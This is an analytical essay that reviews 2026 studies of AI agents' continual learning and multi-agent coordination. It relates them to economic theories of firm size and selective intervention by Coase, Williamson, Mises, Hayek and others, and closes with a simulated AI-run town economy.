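Perfect records don't guarantee that workers will use them well. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents series of related tasks. In one series, they answered 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels and prices in a mix of cents and dollars. Halfway through, a reorganization of the database made part of what they had learned obsolete. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with access to its whole history, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement over starting fresh each time. The same model achieved 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. The agents often held on to early mistakes after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong.

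The 25.4% is relative to a perfect score, which may be impossible for any learner. Special memory systems weren't always worse than plain history, since one did just as well with GPT-5.4. But they didn't solve the problem, and the most expensive system gained only 8.6%.

In a later set of tests, experience helped AI agents mainly by letting them start faster. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, had five agents build prediction models and find equations, usually with 30 minutes per task. Each agent worked through a series of related tasks in two ways, either keeping its files and history or starting fresh on each task. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, agents with experience led those without it by 24 points out of 100, but by the deadline they led by only 1.2. Only Sonnet 4.6 had clearly better final results, with a gain of 7.6 points,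 while the changes for the other four ranged from −0.9 to +0.4.

This matters less to a company that isn't in a hurry. It also reflects partly well on the models, since a fresh copy that can catch up in half an hour doesn't need much experience. However, Qin and colleagues saw AI agents apply old lessons too broadly and replace good solutions with ones that only looked better on the available data. In a separate test, they gave fresh copies summaries of earlier work. For two of the four models, summaries from unrelated tasks improved the final results about as much as relevant ones.

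Other experiments are more encouraging. In *SCLATE* (2026), AI agents with any form of memory outperformed the same agents without it over 30 simulated workdays, although adding a second memory system to the built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports that a library of only three lessons raised success on 165 varied tasks from 36.4% to 52.7%. However, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which a model kept rewriting its notes into shorter summaries. The notes helped at first, but eventually the model did worse with them than with no memory.

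Errors in the notes are probably one reason. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) let AI agents explore a simulated island for 30 hours, keeping only their written notes from one hour to the next. These agents generally did better on later tests than newcomers. But one recorded as fact that nobody could set down a certain rock, then discovered hours later that it had tried at the wrong height. The agents rarely deleted anything they had written, and performance improved when the researchers removed a false belief from one set of notes.

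A company could test lessons before storing them. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that testing exposes some harmful lessons, and that stating when a lesson applies can fix others. Machine workers could run such tests on thousands of old cases, which few human companies would have time to do. None of these experiments included human workers, so they can't show whether AI agents learn from experience worse than people do.

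### Running out of variety

Price's equation also depends on S, the gap between the best and the average, which is zero when all copies do the same thing. March showed in 1991 how an organization can lose its variety by learning too quickly. In his simulation, 50 employees begin with different beliefs about 30 features of the world. They gradually adopt the company's official beliefs, while the company adopts the beliefs of employees who are right more often than it is. Learning stops when everyone agrees. Companies generally ended up knowing more when employees adopted the official beliefs slowly, because unusual but correct beliefs survived long enough for the company to adopt them. Some staff turnover could also help, even though newcomers knew less on average.

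Patel's central AI system, which would absorb what every copy learned and immediately send it back out, resembles the fastest learners in March's model. It has an advantage over them because a machine company could examine the evidence for each belief, while March's company knows only which employees are right more often overall. The machine company could also keep minority views on file, but it would still have to decide to look at them.

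Current AI agents often agree too early. In experiments described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 AI agents that started work on a game at the same moment gave their version of the code the same name. In another experiment, all four members of a group received facts that favored the wrong choice, while the facts that favored the right one went to individual members. Groups of the strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Human groups also discuss what everyone already knows and don't press the facts that only one member has.

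In *Athanor* (2026), four AI agents worked together for days to improve a language model. They had 447 datasets to choose from but looked at only 43, and a single dataset made up at least 76% of the public data in each agent's first training mixture. After 36 hours, one agent noticed this and began a new version with other data. The new version scored about 55, compared with 62 for the team's best, so the agent dropped it. This may be what Levitt and March called a competency trap, in which a familiar method does well because the team has practiced it, and a better one never gets enough practice to catch up. Alternatively, the dataset they relied on may have been the best one. No agent ran a controlled comparison, so neither the agents nor an outsider could tell.

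Telling AI agents to explore more might not be enough. *RoboBuilder* (2026) grouped the designs from 120 attempts to build robots into families of similar ideas. Moving to a new family usually brought a larger gain than refining the current one, and for Claude Opus 5.5 the average gain was 4.7 times as large. Half of that model's attempts still never left their first family. But on tasks with both successes and failures, the number of families an agent tried early on did not predict whether it would succeed. None of the 22 failed attempts had tried a family that worked in any other attempt, so the agents needed better ideas about which families to try.

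The same can happen to a company's strategy. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models an industry in which AI agents choose each firm's business model and learn from the results. The market settles into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which nothing that happens contradicts the agents' beliefs. Their forecasts are accurate for the strategies they use but may be badly wrong for those they never try. An owner who checked the forecasts against the company's results would find no errors. To find out whether another strategy was better, the company would have to try one that, according to its best forecasts, would lose money.

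## Why a large firm cannot act like many small ones

An industry of separate firms tries many strategies at once, because no single owner has to approve them all. A large company could get the same variety by leaving its divisions alone, and could step in whenever two divisions would gain from working together, which separate firms often can't arrange. So it should never do worse than the separate firms, and should sometimes do better. If large firms still do worse, size itself must be a disadvantage in some way.

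Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, calls this policy selective intervention. He points out that most explanations of why firms stop growing don't hold for a firm that follows it. These include his own theory of control loss, since layers of managers can't distort instructions that the head office doesn't send. Van Zandt and Radner would reply that a company whose divisions decide everything for themselves is really several firms. But its head office still has the power to intervene, and Williamson thinks this power causes the harm.

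### Where a firm ends

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist in a market economy. Economists had taught that prices coordinate production, yet a worker who moves from one department to another usually does so because a manager gave an order. Coase answered that using prices is costly, because buyers have to find out what the prices are, then negotiate and sign a contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many of those contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits and the employer can decide the details later.

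Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He argued that a firm grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the transaction to another firm. The internal cost rises because managers must direct more varied and spread-out work, and they make more mistakes. This explanation may not hold under selective intervention, because a company that buys a well-run supplier could leave the work to the people already doing it, and its managers would have nothing extra to direct.

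### The promise to stay out

Williamson imagines a company that buys a supplier and keeps the former owner on to manage it as a division. To keep the manager motivated, the company lets the manager keep the division's profit. It also agrees on a formula for the price it will pay for the division's products, and promises to interfere only when the company and the division together would gain.

The first problem is that a manager who keeps this year's profit but no longer owns the machinery can gain by neglecting it. Suppose skipping $10,000 of maintenance this year lowers a machine's value by $30,000. An owner would pay for the maintenance, but the manager gains $10,000 by skipping it, and the company loses $30,000.

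The company can also cheat the manager. If the division finds a way to save $2 million a year, the head office can take most of the saving by cutting the price it pays the division or charging it more for shared services. An independent supplier could refuse the new price and use its machines to serve other customers, but the manager can't because the company owns the machines. Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, adds that managers who don't believe the promise will protect themselves in ways that reduce the value of the business. The company can avoid these conflicts by paying a salary instead, but then the manager has less reason to look for savings.

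Williamson gives some examples, which he calls merely suggestive. In late 1980 Tenneco, a conglomerate with almost 100,000 employees, bought Houston Oil and Minerals, which had 1,200. Tenneco promised to run it as an independent subsidiary and offered its oil explorers special bonuses. But bureaucracy delayed the bonuses, and a Tenneco vice president explained that the company had to "apply the same standard of compensation to everyone." By October 1981 Houston had lost 34% of its managers and 25% of its explorers. In 1984 General Motors bought only 11% of Teknowledge, a small technology company, explaining that buying all of it would "kill the goose that laid the golden egg".

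*Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?* (2006), a blog post on Williamson's argument, says that calling selective intervention impossible goes too far, because promises are also hard to keep in markets. After a supplier builds a special machine for one customer, that customer may demand a lower price, which economists call hold-up. Firms exist partly to avoid this. The post concludes that one should weigh broken promises within firms against those in markets. That seems right, and it means that Williamson has identified a disadvantage of size rather than an absolute limit.

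### What changes with machine managers

Parts of the argument assume that the staff are human. Tenneco's rule about equal pay matters only if employees compare their pay. Williamson also thinks that firms forgive failure too easily, because employees expect a fair hearing, whereas a customer can drop a bad supplier. Managers might feel less obliged to give a machine a second chance.

A machine manager told to maximize its division's profit this year would also skip the maintenance, because skipping it doesn't require greed. The obvious remedy is to tell every manager to maximize the long-term value of the whole company. If they all really had that aim, division managers wouldn't care whether the head office took credit for their savings, and most of Williamson's case would fail. How well his argument applies to a machine workforce therefore depends largely on whether the workers share an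 aim.

Two difficulties would remain even then, because they require only a head office with power and imperfect information. The first is that the head office may intervene too often. Suppose it has 100 opportunities to overrule a division. Overruling would gain the firm $1 million in each of 10 cases and lose it $1 million in each of the other 90. If the head office judges each case correctly 80% of the time, it will overrule the division in 8 of the good cases and 18 of the bad ones, and lose $10 million overall. A head office that knew these figures would leave the division alone. But Williamson observes that managers regularly overestimate how much complexity they can handle, and an AI model with no ambition could still be overconfident.

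The second difficulty is with outsiders. Suppose a battery maker supplies three car companies, and one of them buys it. The other two may take their orders elsewhere, because their rival could now see their plans or delay their deliveries. Williamson mentions this problem only in a footnote, since the company could in theory buy the rivals too. It may be one of the parts of the argument most likely to hold for a machine workforce, because the other customers would worry about the battery division's workers being loyal to their new owner, and machine workers could all be perfectly loyal.

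### Could a machine head office bind itself?

Williamson suggests that a company can avoid the temptation to meddle by refusing mergers that promise only small gains. A machine head office might be better able to commit itself not to meddle. Hadfield and Koh describe how programs that can read each other's code can make commitments that people can't. For example, a company could let a short program control a division's budget and prices. The division could then read the program to confirm that nobody can change them before the end of the year.

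This would work well for simple promises. A promise to intervene only when it helps is much harder to put into code, because the program would have to determine whether an intervention helps, which is usually what the two sides disagree about. The rule could require the division's consent, but then a division could block changes that benefit the company as a whole. It could require the head office to compensate the division for any loss, but a division with its own aims would have reason to exaggerate its losses. A rule that forbids all intervention is easy to check, but under it the company loses the gains from being one company.

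Hadfield and Koh mention two other possibilities. Designers can choose a machine's preferences more freely than an employer can choose a person's, so a company could try to build a head office that prefers to keep its promises. Machines might also gain an advantage by deliberately not storing some information. A head office that kept no record of a division's costs couldn't seize its savings, but it also couldn't tell when the division needed help. The owner can usually undo any of these devices by replacing the program or retraining the model. An outside party, such as a court or a company that holds the only key, would have to prevent this, and the division would then depend on a contract much as a separate firm does.

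### Losing the outside test

Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, prefers a different explanation for the limits of firms, from the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. In 1920 Mises argued that a socialist state couldn't plan production rationally. If the state owned every factory and machine, nobody would trade them, so they would have no market prices. Without those prices, planners couldn't tell which way of making something used up the least value.

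The same problem can arise inside a firm. Suppose a car company's own engine plants make engines for $2,000 each, while independent firms sell similar ones for $1,700, so the company can see that its plants are wasteful. If it then buys every independent engine maker, it can no longer make this comparison. It can still compare its plants with each other, but if copies of one AI model run them all the same way, they may all look equally good.

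Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, added in 1945 that much of the knowledge a planner needs consists of local facts that change quickly. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why. Van Zandt and Radner quote his claim that decentralization is needed to ensure that such knowledge will "be promptly used".

In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalls that the debate over central planning puzzled him as a student. Lenin had said that Russia would be run as one big factory, and many Western economists said this was impossible, yet the West had some very large factories. Coase concluded that a firm is a "little planned society" that survives only if it coordinates work more cheaply than markets or other firms would. Competition therefore determines how much planning there should be, but a firm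 that took over the whole economy would have no competitors.

Even a smaller firm can weaken the pressure on its divisions to cover their costs. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that socialist enterprises expected the state to cover their losses, and so had little reason to control costs. He called this a soft budget constraint. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that it can arise without political favoritism. Suppose a division spends $100 million on a project worth $130 million, then discovers that finishing it will take another $50 million. The first $100 million cannot be recovered, so the head office should pay the $50 million to get something worth $130 million, even though the project as a whole loses $20 million. A division that expects the extra money can propose projects it knows will run over budget.

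Banks face the same temptation to rescue failing projects at separate firms. But Dewatripont and Maskin argue that a rescue is harder to arrange if it needs money from a new lender who knows less about the project, so fewer bad projects get started. A machine division that shared the company's aim wouldn't exploit the head office, but it could still be sincerely too optimistic, and a company that financed all its own projects would never have to convince an outsider.

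### Would more computing power replace prices?

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises and Hayek in 1967 that a computer could now solve a planner's equations in less than a second. Patel goes further and imagines that Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive. The AI could simulate how regulators and rivals would respond to an acquisition over three years, and then evaluate a thousand alternatives.

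Lange's reply addressed the arithmetic but not Hayek's point about collecting the facts. Machine workers would help with that as well, since they could report a broken machine or a late delivery within seconds. They might also learn what customers want without asking. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI agent helping a buyer find a house could notice that the buyer keeps choosing houses near parks. The case for central planning is therefore stronger than it was in 1967.

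A simulation can't provide an independent check. If the AI chief executive wrongly believes that customers will pay for a product, they will pay for it in all thousand simulations. Real customers may not, and the company learns from the loss something that its model left out. Patel accepts this, so he doesn't think a single firm will take over the economy. The argument from Mises and Hayek is therefore strong against one giant firm, but it gives much less reason to expect trouble in a company that has 200,000 workers and still buys and sells in competitive markets.

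Machines could also make the market test less reliable. Hadfield and Koh point out that prices can stop reflecting what people want if the AI systems that shop for them share a bias. For example, if a million copies of one AI system all favored the same seller, they would push up that seller's prices.

### Larger firms or smaller ones?

Coase noted that an invention can change the size of firms in either direction. The telephone made it cheaper to manage distant offices, but it also made it cheaper to deal with distant suppliers. Firms should grow only if the cost of organizing work inside falls by more than the cost of using the market. Suppose these are the coordination costs for one component, which costs the same to produce either way:

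| Situation | Organizing it inside | Using the market | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10 | $12 | Make it |
| AI halves both costs | $5 | $6 | Make it |
| AI cuts the inside cost by half and the market cost by three-quarters | $5 | $3 | Buy it |

Patel concentrates on the first column, arguing that copies of one model would coordinate so easily that firms would probably become much larger than they are now. Hadfield and Koh likewise write that the obstacles to unlimited growth "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI". In their model, as it becomes cheaper to keep different skills in one company, the economy suddenly shifts from many specialized firms to a few large ones. But the time it takes to combine information and the distrust of a rival's customers aren't intrinsic to humans, so the claim is too strong.

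Shahidi and colleagues concentrate on the second column. Coase identified the costs of finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them, and AI agents can do all of this work cheaply. Because an AI agent's time costs so little, it can also bargain with many sellers at once and start arranging a holiday rental more than a year ahead. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to shift the boundaries of firms, but don't say in which direction. They also expect new costs. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers will receive far more applications than they can screen, and sellers may deliberately make their prices hard for AI agents to compare.

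*Going Headless?* (2026) predicts that companies selling complete AI products for fields such as accounting and law will become smaller. Customers used to buy the whole package because assembling the parts themselves was too much trouble. Now an AI agent can assemble them, so these companies should shrink to the parts that are hard to combine. However, *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that somebody still has to take responsibility for the result. If an audit assembled from five suppliers is wrong, the client will want one firm to answer for it, which is a reason to keep buying the package.

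*The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that the best structure also depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date, so the answer may differ between industries. These predictions rest mostly on theory. The 1994 study that linked information technology to smaller firms fits the third row of the table but is a weak guide to the effects of AI.

If AI makes both costs very small, coordination may hardly affect the size of firms. A firm wouldn't decide whether to make or buy a component over a difference of two cents. Taxes, legal liability and monopoly profits would matter more. Coase observed that a sales tax encourages firms to make things themselves, because it applies only to what they buy. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history that its author does not offer as a forecast, automated conglomerates grow because they have the most data on good management. Regulators in this history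 then break them up more readily than they would today, since little efficiency is lost. That is at least consistent, because splitting a company does little harm if separate firms can deal with each other at almost no cost.

### A town where prices hardly moved

Cheap contracts don't guarantee that a market works well. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 AI agents in a simulation of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses where they could set prices and wages. The simulation recorded every payment.

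Business revenue was 4.6 times as high in two-week runs where six tourists arrived every hour as in two-week runs where one arrived about every two hours, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. Total wages were only 3% higher in the busy runs, a difference that could easily be chance, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. In both sets of runs, the owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on their menus.

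Money given directly to the AI agents didn't circulate either. When Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees to 20 of them, the agents still held about 97% of it 13 days later. They spent an estimated 3–4% of the gift, while human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

The owners could easily have raised prices, but they used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues say the simulation's design also made prices slow to change, and they didn't test whether reminding owners to review prices and wages would have helped. The main model was fairly small, and switching models changed every outcome they compared. Real restaurants don't reprice their menus every day either, and the study had no human town for comparison.

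The experiment shows that low transaction costs aren't enough to make a market run by machines work, though it doesn't show that such markets must fail. Hayek's mechanism works only if somebody changes the price of tin when tin becomes scarce. A large firm might not avoid the problem, because AI agents that forget to review a menu could just as easily forget to review the price one division charges another.
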